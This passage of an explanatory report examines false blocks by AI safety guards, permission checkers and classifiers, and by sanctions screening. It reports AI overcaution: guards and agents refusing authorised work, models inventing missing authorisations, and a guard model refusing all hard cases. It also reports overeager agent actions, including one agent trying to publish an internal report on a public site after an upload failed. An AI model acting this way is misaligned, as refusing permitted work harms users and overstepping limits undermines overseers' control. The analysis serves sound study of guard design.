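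There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The models are about a year old. The percentages for Sonnet and GPT-5 rest on eight or nine emergencies each, so GPT-5's improvement under the gate amounts to two emergencies. The gate does nothing when the text is clean, so that improvement came either from an accompanying prompt that marked which text was from outsiders or from chance. The caution condition was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and a separate layer that checks each action might behave differently. Finally, the authors decided scenario by scenario whether handing the case to a human counted as acting. An agent that passed an emergency to a human could therefore be scored as having refused it, although in a staffed control room the result might only be a delay.

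Haiku's refusals depended heavily on how a report was written. Without a defence, Haiku failed to act on 18 percent of emergencies described in call transcripts and 83 percent of those described in terse disaster messages. The cloud provider's content filter also caused some failures by rejecting reports of genuine emergencies before they reached GPT-5.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested chatbots and found a similar problem with cautious instructions. With a prompt that primed it to refuse, the model refused 39 percent of the harmless requests in one set, up from 8 percent with no defenses, and 86 percent in another set. The prompt blocked nothing harmful.

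### Permission checkers and rules that nobody stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the guards on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 operations tasks, such as restarting services and clearing out old files, and an answer key listed what it was allowed to change.

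Claude Code's guard blocked 37 percent of the authorised actions and 46 percent of the unauthorised ones. Codex's guard blocked 10 and 7 percent, and Qwen Code's 31 and 20 percent. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for any guard, so on these tasks a refusal was almost no indication of whether the action was authorised. The samples are small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code, so the tests could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. On a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, the guards blocked a smaller share of authorised actions: about 12 percent for Claude Code, 0.7 percent for Codex and 13 percent for Qwen Code.

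In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the guard approves. A human reviewer with the same information might well have approved the deletion. Of the 143 unauthorised actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

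This explains why stronger models didn't help. When the researchers sent the same cases to a stronger model from the same developer, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell sharply, but for a reason unrelated to better judgement. Telling the guard who owned each file also didn't reduce misses overall, because ownership is irrelevant until someone says it matters.

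The researchers then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named person and project. They gave the guards the same recorded actions again.

| Guard | Authorised actions blocked: before | After | Unauthorised actions approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 2% | 67% | 8% |
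| Codex | 10% | 3% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 29% | 2% | 80% | 20% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the original runs because the guards judged the actions again. Codex's drop in wrongful blocks narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other changes were clear.

Both errors fell because the sentence changed the evidence without changing the guard's strictness. Without the rule, deleting one's own files and deleting a colleague's look about equally suspicious, so changing the blocking threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. With the rule, the probability of a violation drops towards zero for one action and rises towards one for the other, so almost any sensible threshold separates them.

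Giving guards a stated rule also made other information useful to them. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, so a guard must see earlier output to learn whose job it is. In tests of nine models under a common procedure, guards approved 60 percent of unauthorised cancellations when they had the rule but not the output, and 4 percent when they had both.

Some models still applied the rules badly. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 38 percent of authorised actions in that procedure even when the scope was stated, about as many as when it was not. Codex's guard sometimes identified an action as having little authorisation but approved it because the possible damage seemed limited.

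Stating the scope also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 percent of tasks, up from 25 percent. These are best-case results, though. Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, and the benchmark deliberately uses vague requests. A busy user will forget exceptions, and nobody has tested the effect of a partly correct scope statement.

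Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found much the same with rules that an operator writes once and applies to every task. Beno works for a company that sells such a guard, and the 2,643 test actions are synthetic. Each of the 23 rules began as a one-sentence definition. With added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2 percent of hazards, up from 89.3 percent, and interrupted 4.8 percent of harmless actions, down from 30.6 percent. Even before the change, individual rules misfired on only about 2.5 percent of the cases they did not cover, but every action had to pass all 23. On new scenarios, Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60. Strong models detected about as many hazards when general descriptions replaced the names of specific commands, which suggests that they had learned the rules' boundaries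 rather than just matching words.

Siu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they gave ten models a list of what the user was permitted to do and a label showing who had written each document. The models refused 86 percent of unauthorised requests, up from 40 percent, but still failed about 37 percent of authorised ones, almost the same share as before. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22 percent were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material, such as personnel data, without mentioning permission. In another 12 percent, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when nothing in the system indicated this. This error became more common once the models had a permission list, which they could misread.

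Here the agents themselves were refusing, without a guard. The researchers simulated a perfect guard by blocking every unauthorised action. This would have raised the share of pairs passed only from 49 to 63 percent, because a guard cannot make an agent take an action. Some of the failures were due to the test's five-turn limit. Excluding those, the models completed about two-thirds of authorised requests. So stating the rules helps most when the agent or guard making the decision bases it on them.

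### When no answer counts as a block

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 when Yang and colleagues replaced its guard's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the guard's slower second stage. Because Claude Code is fail-closed, each refusal counted as a block. On 224 authorised actions in the banking and messaging tasks, wrongful blocks rose from 23 (about 10 percent) to 134 (about 60 percent).

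The guard had stopped judging the difficult cases and was blocking all of them. Anyone who looked only at misses would have recorded this as a successful upgrade. An operator could catch the fault by counting missing verdicts separately from "unsafe" verdicts, and by testing the guard on known permitted actions after every model change.

Default refusals can make up a large share of a guard's blocks. In tests of *POLAR* (2026), a guard for agents in retail, airline and telecoms service, 833 of 1,745 blocks came from a fail-closed path for actions with outside effects. Nobody labelled those blocks as right or wrong, so it is unknown how much harm they prevented.

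### Rules written after a failure

Organisations often write a new rule after something has gone wrong. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with writing rules in advance. A language model drafted both sets of security rules, which the researchers placed in a coding agent's instructions. The rules written in advance came from a collection of known attacks. The others came from records of an undefended agent going along with harmful requests, with an explanation of what it should have noticed.

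The researchers then showed six models 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks and counted how many they refused on safety grounds. With rules written in advance, the models refused 0.11 to 0.14 percent of the tasks on average. With rules drawn from failures, the average reached 1.49 percent in the worst configuration. One model refused about 119 tasks (16.3 percent) with one bundle of rules drawn from failures, compared with 2 tasks (0.27 percent) with the corresponding rules written in advance.

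The authors' explanation is that rules written in advance usually name specific commands, which seldom occur in harmless work. Rules drawn from failures tend to be broader, such as a warning about a type of justification, and can also match legitimate tasks. For rule sets this broad, the failure-based rules reduced successful attacks by an average of less than one percentage point more than the rules written in advance. The advantage was larger when each rule set covered a single type of threat. Attacks then succeeded 10.1 percent of the time against failure-based rules and 14.5 percent against rules written in advance.

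The 16.3 percent is an extreme value, since 32 of the 36 configurations refused no more than 0.68 percent. The models only read the task descriptions and did not carry out the work, so the experiment would not have caught a refusal halfway through a task. The extreme case is still useful to a company using that model with those rules, because average figures would have hidden it.

### Purchasing and payment agents

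A purchasing agent often has to look up details that its user didn't supply. If the user says to pay Alice, the agent may need to find her account number. Some guards treat this reliance on outside information as a sign of manipulation. For *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one detail changed. In all 24, the action looked more like an attack when the detail came from a legitimate tool instead of the user.

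They also tested AttriGuard, a guard that checks whether the agent would still propose an action if outside text had less influence. It blocked 47.1 percent of authorised actions and 36.3 percent of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a guard should block far more unauthorised actions than authorised ones. AttriGuard's final check was stricter with unauthorised actions, but more than half of them passed an earlier automatic stage and never reached it. A different monitor cut successful attacks from 16 percent to zero, but useful work completed fell from 60 to 28 percent.

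The ventilator maker's agent has to take the valve supplier's bank details from an invoice or a database, and a guard of this type could flag the payment as suspicious for that reason alone.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studies agents that buy small online services. Srivastava and Paul both work for a company that makes a fraud detector, and they generated their traffic from aggregate production records. They tuned the detector to flag no more than 10 percent of honest sessions. In the main test it flagged 6.5 percent of them and blocked 0.9 percent, and in two repetitions it blocked 1.5 and 1.9 percent. At that setting it did no better than chance on eight of twenty types of fraud.

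One of those eight was overcharging by a genuine seller. Honest prices also change, and about one honest purchase in seven cost over 15 percent more than quoted. To catch much more overcharging, the detector would have had to refuse roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. No threshold can solve this if the guard checks only the price. Srivastava and Paul suggest comparing the price with what the seller charges other buyers, which would give the guard new evidence, much as a scope statement does.

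False alarms also accumulated across checks. Seven detectors, each tuned to flag 10 percent of honest sessions, together sent 47 percent of those sessions to review. The median payment was $0.007, and a human review, at an assumed $1, would cost 143 times as much. Checking broke even at a median payment of about five cents, far below the price of an order of ventilator valves.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested fixed rules on payments, such as a list of approved recipients and a spending limit. Uchibeke's company develops the system. The test took 4,371 attempts to trick a simulated bank's agent, made in a public contest, and replayed them on 14 models. At the three levels where the rules allowed payments to some recipients and forbade others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the rules in place, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and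 25,370 payments still went through.

The result shows that fixed rules can be very reliable without stopping all payments. The test did not measure how often the rules block legitimate payments, because every request came from someone trying to trick the agent. It also treated the list of approved recipients as correct, so refusing to pay an honest supplier missing from the list would count as a success.

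Some designs reduce the harm of a mistake instead of its frequency. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes a filter that removes personal details from agents' payment data. It wrongly identified 21 items as people's names, but when this happens it replaces only the affected field and the payment still goes ahead. This approach works for privacy because personal details can be removed without stopping the payment, but a sanctions check has to stop the payment if the recipient is sanctioned.

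Having people review doubtful payments doesn't necessarily prevent wrongful refusals either. *PixSim* (2026) simulates Brazil's instant-payment system and doesn't involve AI agents. Its baseline run refused 404 legitimate transfers over 20 days, of which simulated human analysts refused 361 and the automatic rule refused 43.

### Trick questions and ordinary requests

Tests of wrongful refusal often use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. These tests are good at revealing weaknesses, but they don't measure how often a guard will interfere with normal work. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, compares filters on two benchmarks of misleading but harmless prompts and two collections of more ordinary requests. The filters include six versions of PGuard, which reads a language model's internal signals as the model works. PGuard filters text, not agents' actions.

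The six versions wrongly flagged between 6 and 16 percent of the trick prompts on average. They flagged less than 1 percent of the requests in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, but 7 to 10 percent of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The group treated all of these requests as harmless. If some weren't, some of the WildChat flags were correct. Even so, ordinary traffic clearly varies, and a guard that rarely interrupts one company's users may often interrupt another's.

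The trick benchmarks did not rank the filters correctly. GradSafe flagged 10.4 percent of the trick prompts and 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged 4.0 percent and 5.3 percent. A buyer choosing between them by the trick benchmarks would have picked YuFeng-XGuard, which flagged ordinary prompts almost seven times as often.

Controlled tests are better for comparing two versions of a guard on the same cases, as in the experiment with scope statements. The false-block rate depends on how often borderline cases come up in an operator's traffic, so operators have to sample their own traffic to measure it.

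The Alibaba group also tried sending flagged text to a second, slower model for review. On the simple instructions, the first filter flagged 0.215 percent of the model's responses, or about 60. The reviewer upheld 16 of them, which lowered the block rate to 0.056 percent. This took very little extra computing, because the reviewer read only about one response in 500. It never saw the responses the first filter let through, so it could correct wrongful blocks but not misses.

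## Records from agent guards in daily use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which all make coding agents, have published figures from their own traffic, and they chose what to count. A guard's mistakes tend to do limited harm in coding, because most of the work happens in files that someone can restore, and a blocked agent can often do the task another way.

### What a second look gains and loses

Auto mode, the Anthropic guard for Claude Code described earlier, has a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower judge that re-examines whatever the filter flags. Both stages get the same text except for the final instruction.

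Anthropic ran the guard on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless calls. Adding the judge reduced this to 0.4 percent, so the judge released about 95 percent of the harmless calls that the filter had stopped.

It also released some actions that it should have held. Anthropic had collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of them and the full guard missed 17 percent. That 17 percent is only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out of the company, the filter alone missed 1.8 percent and the full guard missed 5.7 percent.

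In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but had read too much into something the user said. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no wording that improved its decisions overall.

Suppose one call in a thousand is overeager. Over 10,000 calls, the judge then prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets one more violation through. By the expected-cost rule, this is a good trade unless a violation does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block only forces a ten-second retry, 780 of them take a little over two hours, and deleting a production database does far more harm than that. On this arithmetic, the strict filter would be better on its own.

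The arithmetic doesn't account for how people react to a guard that blocks one harmless call in twelve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reacted to constant approval prompts. Some switched to a mode with no enforced limits, and others wrote standing permissions so broad that they covered almost any program. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed. Those users were avoiding prompts, but frequent refusals would probably have the same effect. The harm from a wrongful block therefore includes the chance that it leads the user to turn off the guard, which would then catch no harmful calls.

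### What happens after a refusal

Each refusal by Claude Code's guard includes an instruction to the agent not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in most sessions the agent receives only the name of the rule as the reason, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user is notified and can approve the action for another attempt. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

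If no user was present to answer, Anthropic originally ended the run when it reached either limit. In the current version, the refused action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

Trębacz and colleagues report that across OpenAI's internal deployment, Codex finds an acceptable solution more than half the time after the guard refuses an action. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 went to the guard, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Most wrongful blocks on a coding agent should therefore delay the agent by a few seconds, and many of the others should lead to a question to the user.

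This design would help the ventilator maker's purchasing agent much less. The agent had no other supplier and gave up after two refusals, so Claude Code's rule would not have brought in a human. The limits depend on the number of refusals, regardless of what each one delays. Operators can instead use an Anthropic setting to list commands that must always go to a human, but this helps only when a human is available to answer.

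Agents now routinely run unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If the guard had wrongly refused an essential step at 10:15 p.m., the engineer would not have known until morning. Ending the run would have lost the night's other work, while letting it continue could have produced seven hours of work with that step missing.

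Blocks caused by the guard returning no verdict are even harder to notice. When a separate safety check refuses the guard's own request, Anthropic does not count the resulting block towards either limit, and the user gets no notification.

The alternative route can also be worse than the original one. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before the guard stopped it. A technical fault caused the first failure, but a guard that wrongly blocks an upload leaves the agent in the same position.

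### What a count of refusals leaves out

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's guard blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. Most of these blocks never reach the user, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had earlier seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak present the change as an improvement, but they don't describe the customers' earlier set-up or report how many blocks were correct under either system. The lower rate could mean that fewer actions were wrongly blocked, that more harmful ones were let through, or some of both.

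The software company Gusto checked its own Claude Code records and found a refusal in roughly 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, calls this evidence that the guard is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The refusal rate cannot show that, because either wrongful blocks or real violations could account for all of it. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when the guard stopped him, the agent had in fact been drifting from his request. His account is useful evidence about the blocks he saw, but he may well not have noticed those from which the agent recovered by itself.

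To find out, Gusto would have to draw a random sample of refusals and ask the people who set the tasks what they had authorised. OpenAI monitors how often users override its guard, which takes less work. However, few people will bother to override a refusal once the agent has found another way, and they are unlikely to be awake to override one that happens overnight.

The rate of wrongful blocks also depends on which of the company's systems the guard is configured to trust. By default, Claude Code's guard treats only the working directory and the current code repository as trusted, so it blocks an agent from sending work to the company's other repositories. Anthropic lists this among the most common false positives and advises administrators to name their own repositories and services first. A company that has not done so should expect more wrongful blocks than one that has, even if both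 have the same software and staff.

### Why 0.4 percent and 37 percent can both be right

In the controlled tests described earlier, Claude Code's guard blocked 37 percent of authorised actions on vaguely worded operations tasks and about 12 percent on banking and messaging tasks. The 37 percent rate is about ninety times the rate on Anthropic's own traffic.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the actions involved. The operations tasks consisted of cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting files and code branches, which the guard's rules target. Everyday programming involves far fewer such actions. If one call in a hundred resembled those tasks, and the guard wrongly blocked none of the other ninety-nine, its overall false-block rate would be 0.37 percent.

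The two studies also use different definitions of a mistake. Anthropic instructs its guard to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples of a proper block, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel the job with the most similar name. Yang and colleagues labelled actions using an answer key that the guard never saw. If the agent happened to pick the right job, their method would count the same block as a mistake. The block would leave the user's job running, even though the guard acted sensibly given what it knew.

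Labels for real traffic can also be unreliable. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls in its sample were harmless. OpenAI found that its guard refused 0.9 percent of actions that users had approved, but users approve nearly every prompt they see, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's seven refusals are about 1 percent of the actions the guard reviewed and 0.07 percent of all the agent's actions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the check. If they do, the false-block rate among checked calls is above 0.4 percent.

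The figures also come from different versions of the guard. Anthropic's guard ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Yang and colleagues tested a later release running on Sonnet 5. Yang and colleagues' 37 percent is 19 blocks out of 52 authorised actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 25 to 50 percent. A guard can also judge the same action differently on different runs. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's guard the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Gomes and McPeak had the same problem while building Cursor's guard, and found that a case it allowed six times and blocked four times was usually a sign of an unclear policy.

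| Figure | What it counts | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 0.4% | Harmless calls blocked in Anthropic employees' work | How much will the guard disturb routine programming? |
| Claude Code, 37% | Authorised actions blocked on vague operations tasks | How often will it refuse when nobody has stated the limits? |
| Claude Code, 2% | Authorised actions blocked on those tasks once the request stated its scope | How far can clearer instructions help? |
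| Codex, 0.9% | Reviewed actions blocked although users had approved them | How often does the guard overrule its user? |
| Cursor, 7% | Chats with at least one interruption | How often does a person have to step in? |
| Gusto, 10% | Sessions with at least one refusal, right or wrong | How often does the guard act at all? |

None of these rates transfers to a purchasing agent. An agent that pays invoices spends much more of its time on consequential actions than a programmer's agent does, so the 0.4 percent rate is probably too low for it. The 37 percent rate would be too high if the buyer had written down whom the agent may pay and how much.

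### Claude Fable 5 and the rerouting of legitimate work

Besides auto mode, which checks what an agent does, Anthropic runs classifiers that check what users ask its strongest models and what those models read. In 2026 these classifiers drew much angrier complaints than auto mode did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for selected security organisations. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

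Rerouting may affect a virologist far more often than a novelist, and an average over all sessions hides that difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers. Fable 5 rerouted about 8 percent of the tasks in one broad index and about 35 percent in a test of long agent tasks. One tester found a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions.

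Rerouting does much less damage than refusal. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same testers scored Fable 5 at 93 percent when the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions, and at 56 percent when they counted each refusal as a failure. The substitute did worse on long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the agent tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6 percent of those on which Opus 4.8 took over, though the second group may also have been harder.

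Unattended agents may not get a substitute model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that software built on its API gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. The classifiers also examine search results and files, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block, which is probably what happened to Loukides's news-gathering agent. In biology and two other categories, Anthropic charges for a blocked request even if the model produced nothing. The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but researchers blocked by mistake pay it too.

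### The case for caution and the complaints

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had found in its assessments that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Good and bad purposes are also hard to tell apart in biology. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and under the expected-cost rule a loss that large puts the blocking threshold close to zero. It also considered holding the model back from everyone for weeks or months, but that would not have helped biologists either.

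In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology reroutings by about 85 percent in its tests. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 earlier reroutings had affected requests that Anthropic was willing to let through two months after launch. This is a rare indication of what share of a guard's blocks its operator later considered unnecessary. It also suggests that much of the harm came from the hasty launch, because better rules removed it while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research.

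The cybersecurity safeguards, by contrast, became stricter. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a larger margin than in any earlier launch and a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic has also acknowledged that many users find the safeguards too broad.

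Similar complaints had begun before Fable 5. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. In an angrier post from November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the repair with another developer's open-weight model, and argues that criminals already use such models, so the safeguards hinder only people who follow the rules.

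He is right about his own case. If a freely available model could find and fix the flaw, refusing to help did little to keep that ability from criminals, and it could have left a real product exposed. His argument is weaker for work that only the strongest models can do, because criminals can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Anthropic designed the safeguards to block help with that kind of work, but the classifiers can't always distinguish it from a one-line fix.

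Fable 5's safeguards on requests about building advanced language models were invisible for a short time, so some users could not tell when one had acted. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. That is a real advantage, but users can't report a mistaken block if they don't know it happened. Anthropic then made these reroutings visible.

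### Verified access

Anthropic's main remedy for professionals is to vet them in advance. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Individuals can apply only for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. The second is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and the third is for those that test critical infrastructure such as power grids. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and the higher levels require evidence such as professional certifications. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions a parallel programme for life sciences organisations.

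Verification lowers the probability that a given request is malicious, so under the expected-cost rule the guard can allow more without accepting more risk. One review covers a whole stream of requests, so verification takes much less work than examining each block.

However, the application process asks a lot of someone who has one line of code to change that afternoon, though its demands are modest for a security firm. The November blogger objected to the wait, to handing over a passport or identity card, and to letting Anthropic retain his data. Anthropic aims to decide on the first level within two days and on the second within two weeks, though high demand has made the second slower. Data retention is compulsory except for organisations that already have an exemption for the strongest models. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days.

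Anthropic warns approved users that the classifiers may still block permitted work. In a September letter to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) explained that an approved user who suspects a false positive can submit a form, and its staff will review that specific block. Anthropic also warned in the letter that some activities, including ransomware development, stay blocked whatever the user's status.

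## False matches in sanctions screening

Banks and credit agencies were mistaking customers for sanctioned people long before AI agents had guards. The guard that stopped the ventilator maker's payment used the same screening method as they did.

### From a name to an alert

A screening system compares a customer's name with the names on a sanctions list and gives each pair a similarity score, often from 0 to 100. If a score reaches the cut-off the bank has chosen, the system raises an alert. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, describes how a "level-1" analyst then compares the customer's details with the list entry and either clears the alert or passes it to a "level-2" investigator.

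Screening systems use fuzzy matching, which tolerates differences in spelling, because people mistype names and transcribe them differently from other alphabets. One common measure, edit distance, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. "Sandra Cortez" becomes "Sandra Cortes" with one replacement in 13 characters, counting the space, so the names are about 92% similar. They would trigger an alert at a cut-off of 90% but not at 95%. However, the higher cut-off would also miss a listed Sandra Cortes whose name a clerk had mistyped by one letter.

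When Sandra Cortez of Colorado tried to buy a car, her credit report linked her to Sandra Cortes Quintera, a Colombian on the US Treasury's sanctions list, according to ABC News' *Colo. Grandma's Credit Report Falsely Labeled Her a Terrorist* (2012). Despite the similar names, their dates of birth, which the National Law Review reports were different, show that they are not the same person.

Sometimes even the names are identical. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, give the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. A rule-based matching program scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. One man's address is in Lahore and the other's is in Attock, and they have different fathers and national identity numbers. No cut-off for name similarity could separate them. Companies have no date of birth, so an address, a registration number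 or the names of its owners would have to distinguish the valve supplier.

Huyut's experiment shows that checking dates of birth can clear many false matches. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers and screened them against the UK and EU lists with a cut-off of 85. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the lists, many under altered spellings. The screen raised alerts on 1,653 innocent customers whose correct treatment was clear. A rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the list entry reduced that number to 298. The size of the reduction depends on how many namesakes Huyut included, and the rule would not help with list entries that lack a date of birth, as some older Treasury entries did.

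The rule also has to allow for small errors in the date. A stricter version that required an exact match cleared 49 percent of the listed people who had triggered an alert, because Huyut had given half of them a minor discrepancy such as a swapped day and month.

A bank's screening can flag many innocent customers and still miss people who are on the list. Turkish speakers may write the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman, and fuzzy matching caught only 69 percent of listed people with this kind of respelling. Adding a second method, which compares a language model's numerical representations of names, raised that to 74 percent but also increased total alerts by 27 percent.

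### The Federal Reserve study

In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models judge similar names better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists, covering ten countries, and compared each with four others: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a close variant intended to mean the same thing, and a close variant intended to mean something different. For example, "NPC International" should match "N.P.C. Int'l" but not "NVC International". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the close variants and the researchers reviewed them. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model.

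The study tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers: Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. Each model rated every pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the models with four standard fuzzy measures and a combined measure that chooses among several methods according to the lengths of the names. They also gave the combined measure cleaner text, for example with "ltd" spelled out as "limited", so that the language models would not have an advantage just from knowing common abbreviations.

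Averaged over cut-offs from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the combined measure, the best of the fuzzy methods, and found about 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives and also found about 11 percent more of the true matches.

Fuzzy measures gave high scores to both kinds of close variant, because they count changed characters and ignore what the change means. Raising the cut-off removed false matches, but also many true ones. The language models scored most pairs near 0 or near 100, so moving the cut-off made little difference. False matches and missed matches therefore fell together, as both kinds of error did with the scope statements for coding agents.

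The language models were far slower than the fuzzy measures. The larger models took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, roughly 25,000 times as long as the fuzzy measures, which took about seven milliseconds. At those speeds, comparing one payment with 10,000 listed names in sequence would take a larger model 75 minutes and a fuzzy measure less than a fifth of a second.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which faster methods settle the easy cases. The system first looks for an exact match, which scores 100. For any other pair, it calculates the combined fuzzy score. It treats pairs that score below 45 as different and those above 98 as the same, and sends only the pairs in between to a language model. In a run of 400 comparisons, this cut the larger models' average time from 180 to 99 seconds with virtually no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest large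 model cut it to 49 seconds.

The saving would probably be greater in a bank. Half the pairs in the main test set were exact copies or unrelated names, most of which the cascade can settle by itself, and unrelated names would make up a much larger share of real traffic. But Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds of 45 and 98 from results on their own test data, so a bank would have to reset them using its own records.

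The biggest uncertainty comes from how the researchers constructed the right answers. In the test, "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." are different organisations because the researchers asked for a non-match. In a real payment, the second name might belong to an unrelated bank, or it might be a typing error or a deliberate disguise, and the spelling alone cannot show which. A language model that confidently clears the pair gets a point in this test but might let a prohibited payment through in practice. Similarly, a better reading of the valve supplier's name would not show the buyer who owns the firm.

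Half the pairs in the study were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see, so the study does not show what share of a bank's alerts would still be false after the change. It also left out the names of individuals. All ten countries in it use the Roman alphabet, whereas the languages most represented on the US lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, according to Allen and Hatfield.

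### Language models on harder records

Smith and colleagues used 755,540 pairs of real records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists and similar sources. Analysts judged whether about two-thirds of the pairs matched, and the labels for the rest followed automatically from those judgements. The rule-based matcher wrongly joined about 62 percent of the pairs that did not match, compared with about 4 percent for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study. GPT-4o's rate was about 94 percent lower, close to the reduction Allen and Hatfield reported.

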